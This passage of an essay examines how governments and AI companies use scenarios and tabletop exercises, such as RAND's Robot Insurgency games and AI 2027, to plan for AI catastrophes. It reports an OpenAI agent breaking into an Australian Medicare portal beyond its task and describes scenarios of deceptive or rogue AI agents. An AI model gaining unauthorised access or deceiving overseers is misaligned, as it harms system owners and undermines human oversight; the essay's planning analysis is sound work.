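A film about a danger is hardly evidence for or against that danger being real, because studios choose dangers that are dramatic, whether or not they are likely. Suppose studios would film 30% of the dramatic dangers that are real and 30% of those that aren't. Learning that a film exists then doesn't change the odds that the danger it depicts is real. Viewers should doubt the details, since the writers chose them for excitement, but they can't conclude from the film whether that general kind of event is likely.

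In Tom Clancy's 1994 novel *Debt of Honor*, an airliner crashes into the US Capitol. An official who dismissed a warning because it sounded like Clancy would have been making a mistake, even though the novel was no reason to expect the attacks of 2001. Vessey could have dismissed Reagan's question in the same way, but he asked his staff to look into it.

Biological terrorism may be the next example. The sceptics of 1998 argued that biological weapons were very difficult to make, which was a good argument at the time. CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal on terrorism, accepts that terrorists after 2001 managed only crude weapons, but argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let them create pathogens that earlier militants could not. It considers this more than hype partly because the alarm comes from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. This is a poor reason because,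 as Lawson points out, those leaders have interests too. A controlled trial of whether AI helps untrained people do the laboratory work would be far more convincing.

### Telling a useful story from a misleading one

A planner who wants to use a story can start by tracing its causal path and checking who takes each step, with what, and why nobody stops them. If only some steps are believable, the planner can keep those and replace the rest. Peters rejected the virus in *The Cobra Event*, but a hospital that can't identify an unfamiliar disease is believable. A teenager with a modem could get into a computer in 1983, even if no such machine controlled the missiles.

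Even if a story's path to the event is implausible, the story may still share a principle with more likely events. In the Delft simulator, varied practice helped pilots when the new failure followed the same physics as the old ones, and fiction probably needs a similar connection. Planners can look for one by replacing the exotic cause with an ordinary one and checking which parts of the response still make sense. If the Friday night attack were a faulty software update, nobody would need to phone the server firm about suspending accounts. The water companies would still have to run their treatment by hand, so practice at doing that is useful even if the attack is implausible.

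Before anyone reads the story or attends the exercise, the planner should also write down which decisions it could change. Each should be a decision that an official can approve or refuse after comparing its cost with other uses of the money, such as whether the two water companies each need six more people who can run the plant without computers. "Raise awareness of AI risk" is not a decision of this kind. Somebody should then put the same decision to people who had no part in writing the story. If nobody can name a decision, the story may still be good for training, as the zombie scenario was, but it should not be used to set a budget.

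## Which AI scenarios are governments and companies rehearsing?

In spring 2025, RAND researchers began asking American officials and analysts to respond to an invented attack much like the Friday night one. The scenario, Robot Insurgency, is part of a series of games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. The games use RAND's "day after" format from the 1990s. Girven, who works on the series, says the team had run 52 games across nine scenarios by late 2025.

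### Four runs of a robot insurgency

A game lasts two hours, and its 10 to 16 players don't have to prepare. They play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acted on their own. The agents have spread through networks worldwide, are taking over factories, and don't communicate with anyone.

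Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
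| AI agents acting alone | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

Players in all four runs suggested that the United States invest in finding out faster who is behind an AI attack, because a government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help with computer networks at the same time.

An example with invented figures shows how much that knowledge could be worth. Suppose officials think it equally likely that China launched the attack and that the agents acted alone. The table gives the damage in billions of dollars.

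| | China did it | Agents acted alone | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Cooperate with China | 60 | 30 | 45 |

Officials who don't know the culprit should cooperate and expect $45 billion of damage. Those who do know can choose the better response in either case, so they expect (20 + 30) / 2 = $25 billion. Knowing the culprit is therefore worth $20 billion, and if waiting for the investigators would cost more than that, the government should act before they finish. Real investigators may need months and still disagree, whereas the game gives officials a certain answer after a week.

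The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. An agency deciding what to buy this year can use these suggestions more easily than the others, because they don't depend on knowing who the attacker is.

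The emphasis on finding the culprit comes partly from the design. The researchers hid the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty. Simulated staff also suggested courses of action, so the players did not think of every option themselves. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and in one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts.

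Players asked for many other things, including backup systems for finance, food and health care, a private channel to Beijing, and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them. The game had no budget, so the list doesn't show what officials would give up for them. Smith and colleagues say they may run the scenario again with players who can identify the attacker quickly. This would be better evidence, because it could show whether identifying the attacker quickly changes what players decide.

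### A virus, a race and lost jobs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games, with 119 participants in total, based on another RAND scenario. In it, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and other groups and states then race to obtain similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help just as much against a natural virus.

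*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise about a race to build AGI. China announces a $200 billion programme to build it within a year, and an American company says it has already done so and asks Washington for support. Over six runs, players wanted a credible way to check such technical claims, Girven writes. Such checks would also guard against racing a rival that has dropped out, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. But the script commits China to racing, so players can't try offering a deal first.

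The largest set of games is about the economy and society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers too quickly for existing safety nets to cope. The players had just spent two hours in a scenario that assumed severe disruption, so their warnings are weak evidence about what AI will do to jobs. The warnings are better evidence that people from different professions can't name a programme that would handle such a disruption.

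### What if the government paid for the model?

In 2026 RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals were using an invented AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded and promoted the company that made it.

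The players knew from the start that criminals were behind the attacks. They had more trouble deciding whether a growing number of attacks amounted to a national crisis, and the debate took time they could have spent responding. They had no independent way to test the model, so they relied on what its developer told them. Restricting the model also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, or at least had not supervised it.

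In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

The exercise is well designed because it makes players ask what to do when there is no owner to phone, which the plan for the Friday night attack doesn't address. Afterwards, players wanted both agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and an advance review of which government systems were most exposed. The thresholds specify when a plan takes effect, and officials can write them without knowing which model will cause the next crisis.

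In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two narrower exercises in which companies, federal agencies and foreign partners practised sharing information after a security incident involving an AI system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* states that participants in the second exercise, including companies that run critical infrastructure, tried out a draft playbook. CISA published the playbook in January 2025, and companies can choose whether to follow it. Few other AI exercises have visibly led to a finished document that was tested first.

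### The companies' day after

AI developers also hold exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. The executives expected the catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

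According to Curi, the executives were mostly preparing for the public and politicians to turn against them, rather than rehearsing how to restore the water. Their planning focused on educating members of Congress. They knew regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that leaders would turn to after a disaster.

In a crisis, hurried legislators may well pick up whichever bill is already drafted, so it would be sensible for people outside the industry to have drafts ready too.

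The report relies largely on unnamed insiders, and the companies may also run technical drills that nobody mentioned to a reporter. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed only that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which it said "are not treated as inevitable". That statement addresses Lawson's complaint that organisers of such exercises treat catastrophe as certain. But many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. They did not say what counts as major, so the forecast cannot be checked even after that period ends in October 2027.

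### Scenarios to read

Written scenarios can follow events over several years, which a two-hour game can't do. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, contains five scenarios that the government calls "plausible and stretching". They range from one in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected to one in which AI takes off and transforms the economy, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

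The office had written an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) included "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints". Its cover is dated January 2024, but the public could not read it until April 2025.

The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains that the earlier set deliberately left out any new government action so that officials could test a policy by adding it to each future. This works well for comparing policies. An official deciding whether to require licences for AI models, for example, can ask what licences would do if progress stalls or takes off. But governments do react to events, so the method makes every future look worse than it would probably be, and a reader who takes the scenarios as forecasts will be too pessimistic.

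*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, tells a single detailed story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and by early 2027 the agents program better than any human. China steals one of the models. Later that year, researchers find evidence that the newest system is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company continues at full speed and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system it can understand, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

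AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises held while it was being written, whereas exercises are usually based on an existing scenario. In May 2025 the American vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had read AI 2027.

When "AI 2027" came out, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was a better central guess than 2027. By late 2025 his guess was around 2030, and his group's new forecasting model put the full automation of programming about three years later than its old one had. In spring 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, though not back to those in the story. A government that had scheduled its preparations by the story's dates would have had to reschedule them twice within about a year.

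A planner can avoid this by using the order of events and ignoring the dates. In the story, a model is stolen before a later model is found to be deceptive, which suggests improving a company's security before it has a model worth stealing. That advice is the same whether the theft happens in 2027 or 2031. But the order is also a guess, and a planner who prepares only for this order may not be ready if the deceptive model comes first.

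### If-then promises

AI developers also prepare by writing down what they will do if their models develop dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky called these if-then commitments in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users can't easily get this help. Like any plan, this one is based on a scenario, in this case a malicious novice with access to a chatbot.

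A duty officer can see that two water companies have reported an intrusion, but a company has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the tests are often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. In practice, the company no longer needed to show that a model had a dangerous capability before acting, only that it couldn't rule the capability out, which is safer and applies the protections sooner.

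The frameworks of three leading developers covered different dangers at the end of 2025.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Under study, no threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | No | Removed in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |
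| Mass unemployment | No | No | No |

In the same year, Google DeepMind added manipulation to the list of risks it prepares for, and OpenAI removed it from its own list. OpenAI chose to handle the danger through its rules for users rather than dismiss it. Still, two well-informed companies chose different lists after looking at much the same technology.

All three lists leave out unemployment for a practical reason. A developer can test whether a model gives useful advice about a virus, but no test of a single model can show how many people will lose their jobs, because that depends on thousands of employers and on every other model they could use. Any risk that builds up gradually from many sources is hard to turn into a trigger for action by a single company.

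Companies have changed their planned responses as well as the triggers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. People in the questionnaire experiment stuck to their plans too closely, but a company that writes its own plan, and may lose customers by keeping it, risks abandoning it too easily. The race example suggests that this matters most when a developer expects its rivals to go ahead anyway, because it then gains little by stopping alone.

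### The breach in Australia

On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an AI agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved files that were not public.

The dates below come from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia runs the portal.

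| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has a record of the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |

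OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of its agents' training and test runs. It sent the email at 2.42 a.m. Australian time to an address for security tips from the public. Nobody checked the inbox that day. Staff found the message on Friday afternoon but didn't start checking whether the flaw was real until after the weekend.

The harm was small. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the agent had obtained combined statistics and no individual's medical data (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). Hollingworth reported at the time that three other government systems may also have been affected (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts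 rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

Robot Insurgency covers the same kind of cause, AI agents that nobody told to attack, but hardly any of the same work.

| Task | In the Robot Insurgency game | In the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Everyone knows, because people have died | Services Australia starts investigating only after OpenAI's email |
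| Finding the source | Players argue, then the script tells them | OpenAI searches its own records |
| Warning the government | Experts brief the players in person | A company emails a public inbox |
| Telling senior officials | They are already in the room | It takes nine days |
| Responding | Players consider locking down networks and counterattacking | Staff confirm and fix a flaw in one portal |

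It would be unfair to fault RAND for this, because its researchers wanted to know what a president's advisers would do in a very serious crisis, and the medical statistics didn't need a president's attention. But a serious crisis could start just as quietly, with a strange entry in a company's records and an email to the wrong address. Robot Insurgency begins after somebody has already done all the work that went badly in Australia.

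CISA's exercises come closer, because they cover how companies and governments share information after an AI incident. They were mainly for American agencies and their partners, but an American company's agent can break into a computer in any country. Reporting laws can miss such cases too. California passed a law in 2025 that gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody. The Medicare breach did neither, and any report would have gone to California.

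An exercise for the Australian failure would cost almost nothing and could work like the 3 a.m. call to the server firm. Someone at the national cyber agency could send a realistic warning to the public inbox in the middle of the night, without telling the staff, and time how long it takes to reach a person who can shut down the portal.

Australia plans a new AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government has also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A duty to report could shorten the 83 days before OpenAI's email, at least the part after the company knew of the breach. It would not shorten the government's own nine-day delay after the email.

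Other events of 2026 were closer to what officials had rehearsed. In October, Australian agencies took several government websites offline for urgent fixes after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. Players in Robot Insurgency had wanted to be able to shut down vulnerable systems like this while leaving the rest running. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial firms in which one hacker allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where to sell the data. Anthropic could close the hacker's account, but DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so nobody could take back the downloaded copies. Officials who had played the second turn of the European exercise would have recognised this difficulty.

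### Sudden attacks and slow change

Sudden cyberattacks are the main subject of the exercises that governments have helped to run. All three European countries and CISA rehearsed them, and the AI companies also expect one. But exercises cover slower change too. Of the 46 games in the four RAND reports, 26 were about economic and social disruption.

Other efforts also consider slow change. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, held a workshop in Washington with the Windfall Trust (announced in Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*). Participants compared a slow future, in which people work fewer hours than they would like and have less steady earnings, with a fast one, in which jobs disappear before new ones appear. They then voted on what to start doing now that would be useful in both, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More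 Than One Future*. Economists at Anthropic have quantified a similar range of scenarios. In the modest scenario of Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In their extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15% a year, which would double its size in about five years.

It makes sense to begin with cyberattacks because a government may have only hours to disconnect a water company, while it has months to debate a change in the job market. AI agents did break into systems uninvited in 2026, so planners don't have to rely on speculation. Much of the preparation, such as practising how to run a hospital without computers, also helps against criminal gangs and faulty software updates.

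However, institutions can keep rehearsing the same kind of scenario out of habit, even if it was a good place to start. The agencies that hold exercises already employ people who know about cyberattacks, and a two-hour game needs something to happen within two hours. Even RAND's economic scenarios turn the problem into a crisis that requires a decision. In reality, slow change may never prompt anyone to call a meeting. By classing AI as a chronic risk, Britain has recognised that much of the harm may be gradual, but the classification does not set a date for anyone to act.

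Governments may also be counting on help that nobody has rehearsed. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, and look at what businesses and civil society could do. Employers, for example, decide whether to retrain staff or dismiss them, but they do not take part in national security exercises.

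An if-then plan can also cover slow change. In the United States, people who use up their unemployment benefit can get up to 13 more weeks if unemployment in their state is high enough. Under the basic rule, the extension starts without a meeting or a new law once the share of insured workers claiming benefits is at least 5% and at least 120% of its average over the same weeks of the previous two years.

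But this rule assumes a recession. Suppose AI pushes the rate up gradually, by a twentieth of its value each year, from 4% to 6.5% over ten years. The rate r in any year compares with the average of the two years before as

r ÷ [(r/1.05 + r/1.05²) / 2] ≈ 1.08

so it is always at 108% of the recent average and never reaches 120%. The basic rule would not pay out at any point in the ten years, although unemployment would have risen by more than half. A sudden jump from 4% to 5% would trigger it straight away. States can adopt a second trigger, which applies at 6% whatever happened in earlier years, and in this example it would start to pay in the ninth year.

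An exercise could find this kind of fault. Every ten minutes, players could get a year of invented statistics and a budget to spend, and the facilitator could ask whether any existing programme had started paying out. After ten rounds without a payment, the players would probably want to change the rule.

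## How can planners choose scenarios when probabilities are disputed?

Governments mostly rehearse sudden cyberattacks, partly because the agencies that hold exercises already know about them. An agency that wants a better reason for its choice of scenario can use one of several methods, but different methods can lead it to buy different things even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Suppose the cyber agency can afford only one of three preparations. X is an arrangement with firms that rent out servers to suspend an attacker's accounts at any hour. Y is a similar arrangement with internet providers to cut off hijacked home computers. Z trains hospital and water staff to work without computers. The table shows, in invented units, how much loss each preparation would avoid in three scenarios that would do equal damage without any of them.

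| | Scenario 1: agents on rented servers | Scenario 2: agents on hijacked home computers | Scenario 3: faulty software update, no agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the agency puts the probabilities at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it can work out the expected value of each preparation, meaning the average loss avoided, weighted by probability:

- X: 0.6 × 10 = 6
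- Y: 0.3 × 10 = 3
- Z: 5, whatever happens

So the agency should buy X. But if its experts can't agree on the probabilities, it could use minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If the agency buys X and then faces scenario 2, it avoids nothing, when Y would have avoided 10, so its regret is 10. Buying Y and then facing scenario 1 also gives a regret of 10. The worst regret with Z is 5, so under this rule the agency should buy Z.

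Economists also use minimax regret for climate policy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) cites a 2012 study by Iverson, who applied the rule to a model of the climate and the economy without settling how sensitive the climate is or how much damage warming does. The paper also describes max-min, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, and says its results are often too conservative. Suppose the agency could buy a fourth preparation that avoids 10, 10 and 4 units of harm in the three scenarios. Under max-min it would still buy Z, giving up 5 units in each of the first two scenarios to gain 1 in the third. Under minimax regret it would buy the fourth preparation.

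Whichever rule the agency uses, it can only apply it to the scenarios on its list.

### The two-by-two grid

Planners commonly choose scenarios by picking the two uncertainties that seem most important and hardest to predict, then combining two extremes of each. This gives four futures, and the planners write a story for each. For the Friday night attack, the two uncertainties might be where the agents run and whether a human still controls them.

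Phadnis and colleagues studied transport experts who used four scenarios made this way. Each expert worked on one scenario and divided 100 points among the possible investments according to how useful they would be in it. The experts also vetoed one to three investments as wasteful. The organisers then compared the groups' votes. An investment that most groups found useful and none found wasteful was a safe choice, while the value of one that divided the groups depended on which scenario occurred.

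A grid can show how two factors affect each other. For example, Convergence Analysis combines the date of AGI with the difficulty of making it safe in a grid. A planner who considers each factor separately might prefer AGI to come later and safety to be easy. But if safety is easy, the planner might want AGI sooner, for its benefits.

The weakness of this method is that each grid varies only two factors and leaves out the rest. The cyberattack example had ten uncertain factors, which make 45 possible pairs, so two competent teams could easily draw grids with nothing in common. If neither team chooses whether the phones work as a factor, the phones work in all eight scenarios. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig 2011) quotes RAND analysts who considered any small set of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary" and warned that the way planners sort them can bias the conclusions.

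### Sampling every combination

Planners can also state their factors in advance and write a scenario for every combination of values. Even with two values each, the ten factors of the cyberattack would require 2^10 = 1,024 scenarios, so planners have to leave most factors out with this method too. The advantage is that anyone can see which ones they kept.

Mengesha and colleagues tried this for AI emergencies in August 2026. They chose four classes of threat and three two-valued factors for each.

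| Class of threat | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Few or many have the capability | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or hasn't begun improving itself |
| Concentration of power | Intended or not | Authorised or not | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or not | Authorised or not | Few or many have the capability |
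| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or not | Few or many have the capability | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three two-valued factors give eight combinations for each of the four classes, so there should be 32 scenarios. The paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so presumably some combinations have no scenario. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers kept the most severe. They aimed for variety and ignored likelihood, partly to avoid the bias of the American planning scenarios, where 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism.

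But a list without probabilities can still act like a set of probabilities. Go back to X, Y and Z, and suppose the agency gives its three scenarios equal weight. X and Y then avoid 3.3 units on average and Z avoids 5, so Z is the best buy. Now somebody adds four near-copies of scenario 1, in which the agents rent their servers from other firms or attack on other days. If all seven scenarios count equally, the averages are

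- X: (5 × 10) / 7 ≈ 7.1
- Y: 10 / 7 ≈ 1.4
- Z: 5

and X is the best buy. Nobody has claimed that attacks from rented servers are likely, but the list now gives them a weight of five in seven, or about 71%.

Sampling every combination prevents some of this. Adding a factor that makes no difference to the response duplicates every scenario equally, so the weights stay the same. Splitting a value can still change them. If planners divide "rented servers" into "rented at home" and "rented abroad" but leave "hijacked computers" whole, the weight of rented servers rises from a half to two thirds. Splitting a class has the same effect. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of their list acts as a hidden weighting, and that another team would have drawn up a different list.

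Minimax regret avoids the problem of copies because it counts only the worst shortfall, which a copy doesn't change. However, a single extreme scenario can determine the choice. If planners add one in which X avoids 100 units, Y none and Z 5, the worst regret for Z rises from 5 to 95 while that for X stays at 10, so the agency should now buy X. Anyone who wants a particular preparation therefore has a good reason to propose a scenario that favors it.

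Kilian and colleagues started with 14 factors, which produced 15 million combinations. To narrow these down, they asked experts to forecast each factor, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best matched clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios can be no more predictive than the experts' forecasts.

### Turning scenarios into capabilities

Capability-based planning lets an agency prepare without writing a plan for each scenario on its list. The agency works out what a government would need to be able to do in each one, identifies the abilities that recur, and checks whether the government has them. The British pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering takes this approach, and Mengesha and colleagues built their scenarios for it.

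One method uses a list of 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing AI systems already in use. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers five questions.

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government manage it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
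| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, for lack of a substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much does it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm does the action itself do? | 1 to 3 |

The answers depend on when the government acts. Raters therefore look for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. For example, cutting off an AI system an hour into a crisis may work well but be impossible to improvise. By the next day, the government may have had time to improvise a cutoff, but it may no longer work well.

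Officials then choose a decision rule, which determines when a capability counts. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it does.

| Rule | The capability counts if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
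| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

Separating the ratings from the rule applied to them is sensible because officials who disagree about how much risk to take can use the same ratings, and a new minister with different priorities can change the rule without redoing the ratings.

The results so far are limited. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and say they consider the rankings tentative. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share.

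Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the pattern holds, a government could start work before it agrees on a strategy. But the rules agree partly because of how they are designed. Four of the five count any measure that helps at least partly, and coordination, much like Z, helps a little in almost every scenario. A government that funded only coordination might coordinate well but leave nobody able to stop the agents.

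Their specific advice is easy enough to follow anyway. They want governments to decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and to check their contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allies. Both steps would have helped Australia before OpenAI's email arrived.

The most alarming result concerns loss of control, where some scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of managing each of the 12, independently of the others. Its chance of managing all of them is

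0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

or 28%. This is probably too bleak, because a yes-or-no rating can't show that a response with one part missing may still do some good. The hospitals in Manchester managed with a draft plan. But if the rating is even roughly right, paying for half the list could achieve much less than half the protection.

The pilot also suggests that governments may be rehearsing the wrong scenarios. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. Most official AI exercises are about cyberattacks, where existing institutions can already do the most. Because the pilot has so few ratings, these results are a reason to collect more before anyone changes a budget.

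The researchers checked their scenarios against the five futures in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, and each scenario could happen in at least two of those futures. Most are a much better fit for the future in which AI takes off than for the one in which progress is slow, so an official who expects slow progress can still dismiss many of them.

Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 judgements from each complete set of raters. The resulting ranking would not show how much of each capability to buy or when, or account for what a particular country already has.

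### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and look for scenarios in which it would fail. They build a computer model of how the plan would work and run it through hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions. Then they search the results for what the failures have in common. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, call this step scenario discovery. Each resulting scenario is a set of futures in which the plan misses its goal. The analysts change the plan to deal with those futures and run the model again.

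A toy model of the Friday night attack starts with 1,000 copies of the agent. After four hours, a minister shuts down every copy on rented servers, and the plan succeeds if fewer than 10,000 copies are still running. The analysts don't know how fast the copies multiply or what share of them run on hijacked home computers, so they try many values of both.

| Copies double every | Copies after four hours | The plan fails if the hijacked share is above |
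|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4,000 | It can't fail |
| 1 hour | 16,000 | 62.5% |
| 30 minutes | 256,000 | about 4% |

The agency has therefore found, without estimating any probabilities, that its plan is weak against fast copying when at least a few per cent of the agents are on hijacked computers. It has also found a remedy, which is to let the duty officer order the shutdown after one hour instead of four. Even the fastest agents in the table would then have reached only 4,000 copies, and the plan would succeed in every case.

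The model also leaves out false alarms, which will sometimes cause a faster shutdown to cut off innocent companies. Without them, speed seems to have no drawback, as a fast missile launch did to planners who considered only surprise attacks. Running the model a million times would not reveal the omission. Researchers know a good deal about what to include in such a model for water supplies or fisheries, but nobody has a well-tested model of how several thousand AI agents and a government would react to each other.

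When a plan "fails in 30% of futures", that share depends on which values the analysts tried, so it isn't a probability. If they include agents that take two days to double, the plan will fail in a smaller share of runs, although it is no better than before. Danzig notes that RAND's analysts wanted their software to err on the side of including implausible futures. That makes sense when looking for weaknesses, but it makes the share of failures even less meaningful.

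### The case for stating probabilities

Forecasters object that an agency can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. If it wants to avoid as much loss as possible on average, buying Z instead of X only makes sense when the probability of scenario 1 is below 0.5:

10 × p < 5, so p < 0.5

An agency that pays for preparations for a scenario without discussing how likely it is acts as if that probability were settled. If the agency writes down its estimate, other people can dispute it and later check whether the agency's estimates tend to be right.

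Someone who prefers minimax regret can answer that Z is a kind of insurance. A minister might believe that scenario 1 has a 60% chance and still refuse to risk having nothing ready for the other 40%. This is a reasonable attitude to risk, but the minister should know that, at those probabilities, choosing Z adds one unit of expected loss.

The agency often doesn't need an exact probability from its forecasters. In the example, X has the highest expected value if scenario 1 is more than 50% likely, Y does if scenario 2 is, and Z does otherwise. Experts who put scenario 1 at 55% and 95% disagree widely, but both should buy X. So it makes sense to calculate the break-even probability before consulting the forecasters. When protection is cheap and the potential loss is huge, that probability can be very low. If £1 million of preparation would prevent £2 billion of damage, it is worth buying at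 any probability above 1 in 2,000. One group of experts may say 3% and another 0.3%, but both estimates justify the purchase.

When the break-even point falls between the estimates, the quality of the forecasts matters, and for AI it has been mediocre. Convergence Analysis cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, held by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. A more favorable analysis found that the site's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A score of 0.207 therefore shows some skill, but hardly enough to choose between estimates of 45% and 55%.

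Convergence Analysis proposes combining the two approaches by using scenarios to identify which questions are worth forecasting. Few plans work in every scenario, so planners eventually have to judge whether the scenarios where a plan works are more likely than the others.

### Asking insurers to price a story

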